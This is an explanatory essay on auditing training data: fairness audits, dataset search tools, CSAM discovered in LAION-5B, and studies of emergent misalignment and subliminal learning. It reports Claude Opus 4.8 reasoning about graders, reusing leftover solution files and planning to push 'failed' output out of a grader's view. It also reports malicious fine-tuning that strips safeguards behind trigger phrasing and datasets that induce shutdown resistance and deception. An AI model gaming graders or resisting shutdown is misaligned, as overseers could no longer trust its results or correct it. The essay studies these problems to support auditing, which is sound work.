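If retraining without a column changes nothing, that is weak evidence that the information in it didn't matter. Suppose the lender's table also had a column for type of tenancy, and nearly everyone on a short lease had recently moved. Deleting the column on moving house would barely affect approvals, because training would put the weight on tenancy instead. For the same reason, deleting race from a table does not make a model neutral when the neighbourhood column is still there. The auditor therefore has to work out which columns are related and delete them together.

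Comparing people who match on every recorded column is not enough either. Two applicants with the same income and moving history always get the same answer from the lender's model, whatever their group, so that comparison would find no gap. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing people who present the same risk, and applies this to records of 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked Black and Hispanic people 13 to 14 percentage points more often than white people. Adjusting for everything the officers had recorded before the frisk shrank the gap to 3 or 4 points. Comparing people with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon put it at about 15. The usual adjustment hid most of the gap because it included items such as "furtive movements", which were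 correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly.

This study also weakens the contrast between people and machines. Human officers made the decisions, and an audit was possible because they had to fill in a form after every stop. But nobody could rerun the officers' decisions without the box for furtive movements, as one could rerun a model without one of its inputs.

### Causes outside the table

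Removing the column on moving house still leaves a gap of 10 points, because the groups' incomes differ. Nothing in the lender's table explains why fewer people in group B have high incomes. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, responds to a proposal that relied on technical tools to make algorithms fair. Kim argues that bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code, so even a carefully designed system can reproduce it, and concludes that somebody has to look at the actual outcomes.

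Kleinberg and colleagues accept that part of a gap may come from outside the firm, and they include it in an equation. Let D(v) be the average of some quantity v in the advantaged group minus its average in the disadvantaged group. Let f be applicants' true performance, g the outcome that the firm chose to measure, h the ideal prediction from the inputs it collected, and t the prediction that its training actually produced. In slightly simplified notation:

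D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

The terms on the right cancel to leave D(t), so the equation is always true. It is useful because it splits the gap into parts. The bracketed terms are what the firm added through its choice of outcome, inputs and training procedure, and D(f) is the difference that existed before the firm did anything.

However, nobody has f. An auditor can measure what happens when one recorded choice replaces another, as with the column on moving house, but needs an independent measure of performance to tell whether the firm chose the wrong outcome. The lender's table also leaves out everyone the lender turned down, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that natural experiments may help. For example, if two loan officers differ in strictness and applicants reach them more or less by chance, the more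 lenient officer's records show whether some of the people the stricter officer would have refused repaid their loans.

An audit of the training data would miss some of what Kim wants auditors to watch, because it never enters the data. An online lender can create disparities through the way it presents and markets its offers, as Jung and colleagues note, and staff may override the model's scores more often for some applicants than for others. This limits the argument from discrimination law but does not contradict it, because that argument starts from a gap that somebody has already observed in the outcomes.

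### Secrecy and storage

Companies may also refuse to hand over the data. Lo (2022), in *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning*, argues that a model's opacity makes such a refusal harder to defend. In ordinary software, the firm's programmers understand the code much better than an outsider could, so complexity helps the firm hide what it is doing. With a trained network, the firm's own engineers cannot interpret the weights either. Their advantage is knowing how they collected the data, which model they chose and how they set it up, all of which an auditor can learn. Lo has in mind something like a financial audit, which can examine training separately because it usually runs on different computers from the finished product and much of its code comes from standard libraries.

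Lo is right that this deprives firms of one excuse, at least where the auditor gets the same access as the firm's own staff. His argument about trade secrets is less convincing. He reasons that a firm can hardly claim an audit of its training would expose proprietary knowledge, because a model's complexity lies neither in its code nor in a patentable algorithm. But he also writes that what makes a model unique now lies in the raw data, which gives a firm a strong reason to guard that data. An auditor bound by confidentiality, as accountants are, could avoid this problem. Lo expects few private companies to admit outside auditors without incentives or regulation.

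Storage is less of an obstacle for a lender, whose table might fit on a laptop, than for systems that learn continuously from large amounts of new data. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that storage for those systems could be quite expensive. But they point out that after the 2008 financial crash, American law required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market, so legislators have accepted heavy record-keeping where they thought the benefits justified it.

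When a system keeps changing, an auditor must also decide which version to audit. Regulators have asked lenders to list the variables behind their decisions and the weight on each, but according to *Financial regulation in the age of the platform economy*, AI-based lending will keep changing as new data arrive. In web search and online advertising, a company may not have stored enough to reconstruct its system at a given moment. Lo describes a more manageable arrangement, in which online recommendation services retrain perhaps once a day or once a week and then copy the new weights to the machines that serve users. A company that works this way could archive the data with each version.

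### What language models lack

Kleinberg and colleagues limit their argument to decisions a firm makes many times, with a trainer, a screener and a dataset that are fixed and stored. The lender example also depends on a defined outcome that somebody can check later, a table with named columns, and retraining that is practical to repeat. A large language model meets few of these conditions, although their 2020 paper came out of a colloquium on deep learning.

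Pretraining has a defined outcome, which is the next piece of text. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women will find no labels for the quality of advice in that data, and a model can be very good at predicting text whether or not it does so. Post-training data fits the argument better because its ratings and rewards record what somebody wanted from the model. An auditor can check, for instance, whether raters preferred answers that flattered them.

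Information is also harder to remove from text than from a table, because text has no columns to delete. An auditor can quickly delete the record of recent moves from the lender's table. To remove everything that bears on gender from a huge collection of web pages, the auditor would have to take out names, pronouns and most stories about people, and a model trained on the remainder would do badly at many other tasks.

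Retraining the lender's model takes seconds, but repeating a large language model's pretraining with one source left out would require an enormous number of computers for a single comparison. Fine-tuning takes much less computing, so reruns are realistic for small datasets that developers add late in training, but much less so for most of the data the model learned from.

Employers increasingly use generative AI to guide employment decisions, and Jung and colleagues warn that it may favour vague ideas of "leadership" or "fit" that put some groups at a disadvantage. An employer who asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs has not chosen an outcome, a set of inputs or a training sample for an auditor to examine, and the company that trained the chatbot did not choose them for ranking CVs. A rejected applicant's lawyer could still test the chatbot without access to its training data by changing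 the names on thousands of CVs, resubmitting them and comparing the rankings. To learn something from the training data, an auditor would have to search through the documents it contains.

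## What can an auditor find by reading the training data?

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo 2 language models for anyone to read. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data for the 32-billion-parameter model contains 3.2 billion documents. Reading them all at one a minute, eight hours every day, would take about 18,000 years. Auditors therefore read a small sample, search for something in particular, or leave most of the reading to other models.

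### Random samples

A random sample shows what is common in a dataset. As with the test sessions in the audit of Opus 4.8, an auditor who finds no example of a fault in *n* randomly chosen documents can be 95% confident that it affects less than about 3/*n* of the dataset. If the auditor reads 3,000 documents out of a billion and doesn't find the fault, the limit is about one in a thousand, so about a million documents could still have it.

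This limit is in one respect more trustworthy than the one for test sessions, because an auditor who has the whole dataset can sample it at random, whereas nobody can randomly sample a model's future uses. But it assumes that the reader recognises every bad document in the sample. If a fraction *q* of documents is bad and the reader notices only a fraction *s* of the bad ones, the chance of noticing a fault in any one document is *qs*, and the limit on *q* rises to 3/(*sn*). If the reader misses half the bad documents, the limit doubles from one million bad documents to two million.

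A sample of the whole dataset also reveals little about its smaller parts. Only 1.7 million of OLMo 2's 3.2 billion documents are post-training examples, so a random sample of 3,000 documents would include one or two of them. Since those examples turn the model into an assistant, an auditor should sample them separately.

When a sample does contain the fault, the auditor can scale up the count to the whole dataset. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, did this for CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images for training image models. They downloaded a random 0.1% of it and looked for personal information, including CVs. Those 12.8 million images were too many to look at, so a program extracted the text inside each one and searched it for words such as "resume". This flagged 3,770 images. The researchers looked through the 3,634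 that were still online and found 805 legible CVs and cover letters that were not obviously fake. In 168 cases they also found the person online, with at least three matching details such as a job title or university.

The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so 168 CVs suggest about 168,000 in total. The chance error in a count like this is roughly the square root of the count, here 13, which gives a 95% range of about 143,000 to 193,000. Hong and colleagues report a wider range, 136,000 to 200,000, to allow for making several estimates at once. The range covers only this chance error, not the CVs that the search missed, so they treat their estimate as a lower bound. A search of the captions found some 14,000 more images, too many for them to check.

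The same audit tested the face detector that CommonPool's creators had run over the images so that faces would be blurred on download. Hong and colleagues had collected 139 images of faces with captions or text that gave a full name along with a religion, race or sexual orientation. The detector had marked faces in only 119. The researchers estimate that it missed real faces in at least 100 million images across the dataset.

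### Searching for words

A search can find a single document among billions if the auditor knows what to look for. OLMoTrace starts from the model's answer. It highlights passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

OLMoTrace is fast because it relies on a suffix array, an index of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list. Searching OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes only about 42 halvings. OLMoTrace keeps the passages that are longest and use the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. On average this takes 4.5 seconds per answer.

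In one test, OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 American mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one step of its calculation word for word in the post-training data. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the matching document caused the output.

Exact matching also misses text that has been changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than another method on pieces of 7 tokens, which seldom include a renamed item. On pieces of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than that method, on a scale where 100 means always ranking the true source first. Each new name breaks a long match into short fragments that many files share. So if a model copied a program and renamed its variables, OLMoTrace would often fail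 to find the original.

A newer tool, *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026), allows for such changes. It also uses a suffix array, but it represents each word by a list of numbers, chosen so that words with similar uses have similar numbers, which lets it find phrases that resemble the query. Ten words with 20 alternatives each make about ten trillion phrases, too many to try, so SoftMatcha 2 builds the phrases one word at a time and drops any beginning that never occurs in the data. In a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens from educational web pages, 95% of searches took less than 0.3 seconds.

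The phrase "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times in that collection, and "olympic gold medalist" occurs 95,816 times. An auditor who searched for exactly the first phrase would find less than 1% of their combined occurrences.

Yoneda and colleagues used the tool to look for test questions in the training data, since a model trained on a test's questions may get a misleadingly high score. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions from seven widely used tests. Near-matching flagged another 36, and the researchers checked these by hand and found that 29 were real matches. One was an arithmetic problem that appeared in the data with different numbers, followed by its solution.

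Near-matching therefore added only about 9% to the exact matches. The tool compares single words, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States", and it would probably also miss a question rewritten in a different order. Any large developer could build such an index, though. This one took 54 hours to build on one large rented computer and fills 21.6 terabytes, about three times as much as the text alone.

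### Offensive labels and illegal images

The Tiny Images dataset held about 79 million pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) recounts that the pictures were too many and too small for people to check. The dataset's category names, about 76,000 nouns from a database of English words called WordNet, were mostly out of sight, but they were in a file that anyone could search. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Prabhu and Birhane found racist and misogynistic slurs among these names, with pictures of people filed under them. The dataset's curators withdrew it after the press reported the findings.

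The team behind ImageNet, the best-known image dataset, had decided to remove 1,593 categories of people from its data. Prabhu and Birhane then looked for those categories in another collection, Tencent ML-Images, and found that it still contained at least 315 of them.

For ImageNet itself, Prabhu and Birhane had to examine the pictures. They ran existing models over a widely used subset of more than a million images in 1,000 categories, to count faces and score each image for sexual content. Five categories had notably high scores, and a search by hand led to 62 images that they classed as misogynistic. That number is a minimum, because they used the models' scores to choose where to look. The models were also not very accurate. One counted 101,070 people, while another counted 132,201 despite covering fewer images, which Prabhu and Birhane attribute to more false detections.

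The most serious find so far concerns LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to captioned images that the non-profit LAION published for research. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The discovery began when a researcher noticed keywords in some captions that suggested images of child sexual abuse, and told David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory (Fortune, 2023).

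Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, compared the dataset with child-protection organisations' lists of digital fingerprints, called hashes, of known illegal images. He used both cryptographic hashes, which match only identical files, and perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which also match resized or slightly altered copies. To find images not yet on any list, he used classifiers and searched for images similar to known ones, and outside organisations then verified the new candidates. The report identified 1,008 links to illegal or probably illegal images.

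A random sample would almost certainly have missed them. One link in about 5.8 million was bad, so an auditor would have had to look at about 17 million random images for a 95% chance of seeing one. A classifier alone would have produced 5.8 million false alarms if it wrongly flagged just one harmless image in a thousand. Thiel had a reason to look because of the caption keywords, and he used the hashes to confirm his suspicion.

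404 Media reported that LAION's leaders had acknowledged this danger in public chats, and LAION had filtered the data before releasing it. After the Stanford report, LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) describes matching the data against 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations, along with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the original 1,008. LAION could do this without anyone opening an image, because it already had hashes of the whole dataset from an earlier study.

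LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But the bound covers only images that these organisations already knew about, since an unreported image has no hash to match. LAION concludes that current filters are not reliable enough on their own. As a precaution, it also removed about 65 million images that had both a high classifier score and suspicious words in the caption, roughly 29,000 for each link that matched a hash.

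An audit for faults like these only needs to examine the data, because a stranger's CV or an illegal image should not be in a training set, whatever a model learns from it. The grass in Pomerleau's pictures was a different kind of fault. Each frame was a good picture of a road, but grass appeared alongside the right answer in all of them, so a list of forbidden words or images would not have caught the problem.

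### Looking for patterns with another model

An auditor can look for such patterns by asking a language model to find them in the data. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this with 990 ordinary texts and ten planted ones. The planted texts had odd combinations of features, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, or the rules of baseball explained in slang. They asked a language model for up to ten correlations in the collection, "even if small", and repeated this with the texts in ten different orders. The model found the planted patterns in only some of the orders.

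Their own method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into features. The network need not be the model under audit. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, processes each text, and the autoencoder records which of about 61,500 labelled features become active. This produces a table like the lender's, with a row for each text and a column for each feature, and nobody has to choose the columns in advance.

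A program then calculates how strongly each pair of features *i* and *j* goes together:

NPMI(i, j) = log[ p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j)) ] / −log p(i, j)

Here *p(i)* is the share of texts with feature *i*, and *p(i, j)* is the share with both. The score is 0 if the features are unrelated and 1 if they only ever appear together. Suppose 10 texts out of 1,000 have both features and no other text has either. The score is then 1. If 100 of the other texts have only the first feature, the score drops to 0.48. The program discards pairs with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "pet", because those connections are obvious.

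This method recovered the planted patterns. In a set of internet comments, it showed that offensive language often appeared alongside mentions of race, gender and religion. Jiang and colleagues also applied it to the post-training data of Tulu 3, another open language model. There, mathematics questions in a particular format were paired with answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". The trained model had learned this pattern and produced the phrase when given questions in that format. The habit is harmless, but it arose in much the same way as steering by grass, and this time someone could find it by examining the data.

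The method leaves people a lot of work, because 61,500 features form nearly two billion possible pairs, and someone has to read through the highest-scoring ones and decide which matter. The tests on correlations covered collections of up to 10,000 texts, far fewer than a pretraining dataset contains. The method can also only detect features that the autoencoder has. Goodfire, which built this one, had removed many of its features for harmful content, which are among those an auditor would most want.

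### Data produced during training

All these methods need an existing dataset, but in reinforcement learning, training creates part of the data. The model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An auditor can examine the tasks and the grader before training, but can read transcripts of the attempts only after the model has made them, because each attempt depends on the model's weights at the time.

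Transcripts from reinforcement learning partly make up for the delay because they record what this model did, and their scores record what training encouraged. The web pages in the pretraining data were written by other people for other purposes.

For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand of these transcripts across much of training. An earlier model, Opus 4.7, summarised them in stages and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

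In about 0.1% of the episodes, Opus 4.8 reasoned about what would win a grader's approval, even where this differed from the task's purpose. Sometimes it chose what to submit by predicting what a hidden test would catch. In other cases it worked out the scoring formula from a published baseline score and optimized for it, or submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. It also recovered solutions from old versions of files left in the training environment by mistake. The reviewers found no clear deception unrelated to solving the task, and no sign of unexpected, coherent goals.

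At that rate, someone reading 3,000 transcripts would find about three cases of speculation about graders and might well dismiss them as oddities. Summarising hundreds of thousands turns up hundreds of cases, enough to show a pattern. The larger sample also lets reviewers set a lower limit on how common an unseen behaviour could be. For example, if a behaviour never appeared in a sample of 300,000, it probably occurs in fewer than one episode in 100,000. But that holds only if the summaries leave out nothing important, and a summariser from the same family of models may have some of the same blind spots.

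The summaries also cover only what the model wrote. In about 5% of the episodes it sampled, Anthropic's check of activations suggested that the model was representing a grader it had not mentioned. The two percentages measure different things, since a model can represent a grader without trying to exploit it, but the larger one suggests that transcripts leave out part of what is going on.

Anthropic considers the speculation about graders the most concerning trend in the model's training, though it found no resulting increase in bad behaviour. Another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, reviewed a draft of that assessment and pointed out that there had been no test specifically for a model gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements were desirable.

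Monitoring of the model in use did find a few related cases. In one, a grader checked the end of the session's record and kept Opus 4.8 working as long as that part contained evidence of failing tests. Opus 4.8 opened the program that ran the grader and decided that the grader was wrong. It planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the part the grader checked. Anyone who had read the training transcripts would have had good reason to watch for this behavior, and Anthropic says the review is meant to provide that kind of warning.

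### Auditors with and without the data

These finds do not show how much access to the training data helps an auditor. To measure that, researchers have to give the same auditor different kinds of access to the same models, as Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) did in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They took the idea from an auditing game by Marks and colleagues, in which a team looks for a hidden objective that a model was trained to have. Players of that game know that something is wrong with the model, but Egler and colleagues' auditor had to decide whether anything was wrong, so false alarms counted against it.

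Several companies let customers fine-tune models on their own data, and a malicious customer can use this to undo a model's safeguards. The test included eight models that the researchers had fine-tuned to do this and five fine-tuned for ordinary purposes. None of the eight malicious datasets set off a basic content filter. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10. For each combination of tools, it audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of ordinary ones.

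In the table below, the middle column gives the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a malicious model scores higher than a randomly chosen audit of an ordinary one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The last column gives the share of audits of malicious models that are flagged at a threshold that falsely flags 5% of audits of ordinary models.

| What the auditor could use | Chance of ranking the malicious model higher | Caught at 5% false alarms |
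|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model, before and after fine-tuning | 0.563 | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 0.761 | 29.4% |
| The training data | 0.849 | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 0.788 | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and the standard requests | 0.849 | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and requests the auditor could adapt | 0.865 | 57.6% |

Reading the data worked much better than questioning the model, and doing both worked no better than reading the data alone. Many of the malicious models behaved normally unless a user addressed them in a particular way, which the auditor could often find in the data and then use in its own requests. At a threshold strict enough to avoid all false alarms, the auditor caught the malicious model in 45.3% of audits when it could adapt its requests, compared with 1.9% when it had to use standard ones. So the data was valuable largely because it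 gave the auditor a good guess to test on the model.

The figures for strict thresholds are fragile because they depend on a few high scores among 100 audits of only five ordinary models. With the full set of tools, the auditor caught 56.2% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the result Egler and colleagues highlight. Without the tool for running code, it caught 4.2%, although the overall ranking score was the same. Some of the false alarms may also have been justified, since ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

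The test also made the auditor's job easier than it would be for a whole language model. The auditor could assume that the original model was safe, so any new fault had to come from one fairly small dataset. Auditors who have only the model also depend on the training data, though less directly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that hidden behaviours were easier to uncover when the model had learned them from invented documents than from example conversations.

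The auditor read only a few examples, so it missed things even when the dataset was small. When other models summarised every example for it, the share of malicious audits caught without any false alarms rose from 5.6% to 41.9%. Summarising every example helps when harmful examples are rare, but not when no example looks harmful. One of the eight datasets consisted of sequences of numbers, and an auditor who read them all still could not have told what the model would learn.

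## Can anyone predict from a dataset what a model will learn from it?

To catch a fault like the grass in Pomerleau's pictures before training, an auditor has to predict what a model will learn from the data. Side effects, meaning changes in behaviour outside the subject of the data, are the hardest results to predict. Since 2025, researchers have reported several side effects that few people reading the data would have expected.

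### Insecure code and old bird names

In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned two models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes without warning the user. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the models then wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and behaved deceptively, even when the questions were harmless. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

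Anyone reading those 6,000 examples would have expected the model to write insecure code, but the code alone does not explain the rest of what it learned. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. What the model learned depended partly on why the assistant seemed to be supplying the code.

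Others have since reproduced the result, though not in every model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared the effects of training on insecure and secure code in four models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, and found that alignment fell in all four after training on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that training on insecure code raised GPT-4o's score on a deception test by 23.1 percentage points, but it also cites an earlier study that found no effect in Qwen3-32B.

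Researchers also disagree about what changes in the model. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes asking a retrained GPT-4o what it would do as ruler of the world. The model said it would make kindness mandatory and build a network of "empathy centers", which is odd but hardly malicious. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that small features of the data had large effects. A few well-behaved examples seemed to remove the misalignment at once, but this was largely because their answers differed in length from the bad ones. When the lengths were matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. An auditor would have to foresee an effect that appears in some models and not others, and that may depend on the length of the answers in the data.

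*Mass Producing Training Data With Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) recounts a later experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models on outdated names for birds. The models took on the persona of someone living in the nineteenth century, a kind of result that Betley and colleagues call weird generalisation. A list of old bird names contains nothing harmful. A model can fit it by learning to use old names for birds, or by behaving in general like a person of that time, which would include using those names. The examples do not determine which of the two it will learn, just as Pomerleau's pictures did not determine whether his network would rely on the grass or the road.

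### Numbers that carry a preference

Developers often train a new "student" model on the answers of an existing "teacher" model, a process called distillation. In an experiment described in Scientific American, researchers fine-tuned a teacher to show a preference for owls, had it continue sequences of whole numbers, and trained a student on the results. The student's answers then showed the same preference. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning.

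Nature Asia reports that students in these experiments named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher also gave harmful answers, although the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student start out as the same model. Cloud and colleagues explain this by their shared starting weights, an argument that Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, restate. A simplified version needs only a little algebra. Suppose that giving the teacher its preference changes its weights by a small amount Δ, and that the student still has the original weights. For any input, let *g* be the list of numbers showing how much the output changes when each weight rises slightly.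 The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *g*·Δ (multiply the matching entries and add up the products). Training moves the student's weights so as to shrink that difference:

δ = η(g·Δ)g

Here η is the size of the step. Multiplying the step by the teacher's own change shows whether the two point the same way:

δ·Δ = η(g·Δ)² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change, Δ. This holds for inputs about numbers as well as owls, so the student can pick up the liking for owls along with the rest of Δ. A student with different starting weights has a different *g*, and its weights have different functions, so there is no reason to expect its steps to align with Δ.

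Later work has found exceptions, most of them weak. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of distillations with small models and compared each student with control students, whose teachers had no added preference. The table shows the share of students that favoured the target animal more than any control did, and how much more those students favoured it than their own controls did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
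|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

In experiments with larger models, number sequences also did little to pass traits between model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number sequences written by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. A Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers and a Llama student in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Abilities can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters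 after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, but a student built on a different model did not improve. Tang and colleagues note that ordinary prose seems to pass traits between families more easily than numbers do.

Some of the signal is simple enough to measure. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in their Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises another explanation, that most of the effect comes from a few places in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. An auditor could detect an excess of certain numbers but would have no way of knowing that it was linked to elephants. A record of which model wrote the data would be more useful, because the auditor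 could then test that model for traits the student might pick up.

### Experts and 64 datasets

Researchers used to know of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, too few to test how well people can predict such effects. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to collect 6,575. Each has about 150 questions and answers and makes a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, more likely to show one of eight behaviours, which include encouraging self-harm, resisting shutdown, threatening the user and talking like someone from the nineteenth century. Outside experiments, business-skills data that Anthropic had used to train Claude Opus 4.7 also turned out to have made the model less honest.

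One of the datasets gives everyday advice about lazy colleagues, pasta with chickpeas and houseplants for dark flats. After training on it, the small model answered an insult with a long string of apologies. Of its 80 answers to hostile messages, 11 showed some loss of composure.

Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read such datasets and pick which of the eight behaviours each would cause. To check attention, they also gave every participant one dataset that openly displayed a behaviour, and they excluded the four who got it wrong. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. They saw ten examples from each dataset at first and could open the rest, which they did about a third of the time. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset.

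They were right in 63% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 86%.

After the study, Ye and colleagues retrained models on the 64 datasets and found that every dataset caused at least one behaviour besides the intended one. They therefore accepted any behaviour that the dataset caused as a correct answer, so a guess among the eight options would succeed much more often than one time in eight.

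| What counts as right | Guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| The intended behaviour only | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The 86% depends a lot on one answer, "resisting shutdown". GPT-5.6 Sol considered each of the 64 datasets three times and missed the intended behaviour in 82 of 192 attempts. In 64 of those 82 attempts it answered "resisting shutdown", and 44 of these answers counted as right, because 43 of the datasets cause that behaviour. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on their datasets makes the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, where it used to give a stock disclaimer. Someone who answered "resisting shutdown" every time, without looking at the datasets, would have been right about at least 67% of them, which is better than the human experts did.

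The stricter scoring is more informative, but the choice of datasets affects it too. Ye and colleagues had already tried three models on the collection, and they picked equal numbers of datasets that none, one, two or all three of the models had identified. Those models were therefore bound to average 50% on the sample. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them, though it worked at a higher effort setting when competing with the researchers. It clearly did better than the researchers on the same material, but its 57% score is not an estimate of how often it would succeed with datasets in general.

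The researchers beat chance by 8 or 13 points, depending on the scoring, with a 95% interval about 14 points wide. They did worst on the datasets that looked most like real post-training data, where an auditor would most need accurate predictions. They beat chance by only 7 points on the most realistic-looking third of the datasets, compared with 22 points on the least realistic-looking third.

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on all 6,575 datasets. Of these datasets, 72% increased the intended behaviour in all five models, as did 53% of those that all three test models had failed to identify. Much of a dataset's effect must therefore depend on the data rather than on the quirks of one model, so a better method could in principle predict it.

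Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on AI judges to decide which answers showed a behaviour, that their datasets are synthetic and much smaller than those used in commercial training, and that they tested only single replies. Many of the effects are weak. When they retrained the small model on 540 datasets for a later version of the collection, only 66% passed the test for the intended behaviour again. They had tightened that test because ordinary post-training data was enough to pass the original one for some behaviours. An expert who fails to predict a weak effect, or one that disappears on retraining, has made only a minor mistake. The study is stronger evidence that ordinary-looking data can have side effects than that experts would fail to predict a large one.

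### Examining the data through the model

An auditor can also study how the untrained model responds to the data. One way is to use persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. As Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, describe the method, researchers run the model with instructions to be evil, run it again with instructions to be kind, and subtract the average activations:

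v = ā(evil) − ā(kind)

To screen a dataset, the auditor runs the model over the examples and measures how far its activations point along *v*. An example with a high score may push the model towards the trait even if it looks harmless. Screening takes much less compute than training, but it requires access to the activations. The auditor must also choose the traits beforehand, and before the experiment with bird names, nobody had a reason to make a vector for the nineteenth century.

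Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, propose a method that does not need a list of traits. It works on preference data, in which each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. In theory, the best that training can do with a reward *r* is to change the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* from π₀ to π, where

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

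and β sets how strongly training holds the model close to where it started. If two answers begin equally likely and the reward for one is higher by β, that answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other. The formula takes no account of why people preferred it. If preferred answers are more accurate and also more flattering, both qualities earn the reward.

Bhalla and colleagues use the features of a sparse autoencoder to list the ways in which preferred answers differ from rejected ones more than chance would explain. A person then goes through the list and decides what the model should be allowed to learn. They applied this to Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, and found signs that it would encourage flattery and weaken safeguards. After training on Dolci, the model was indeed easier to "jailbreak", which means getting round its safeguards with cunning prompts, than it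 had been before that stage. This is more convincing than finding planted examples, because the fault was in data that developers actually use. However, the method relies largely on comparing paired answers, and web pages and example answers have no rejected versions to compare.

### A prompt in place of training

Neither method would make much of the owl-lover's numbers unless the auditor already suspected owls. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found a way to turn such data into a readable sentence. Instead of fine-tuning the model to make the answers in the dataset more probable, Hu and colleagues leave its weights alone and look for a system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) that has the same result. With *x* for a question in the dataset and *y* for its answer, they look for the prompt *s* that gives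 the smallest average of

−log p(y | x, s)

Hu and colleagues prove that if the same model wrote the data while following a hidden prompt, no other prompt fits the data as well as the hidden one, given unlimited data and some mild conditions.

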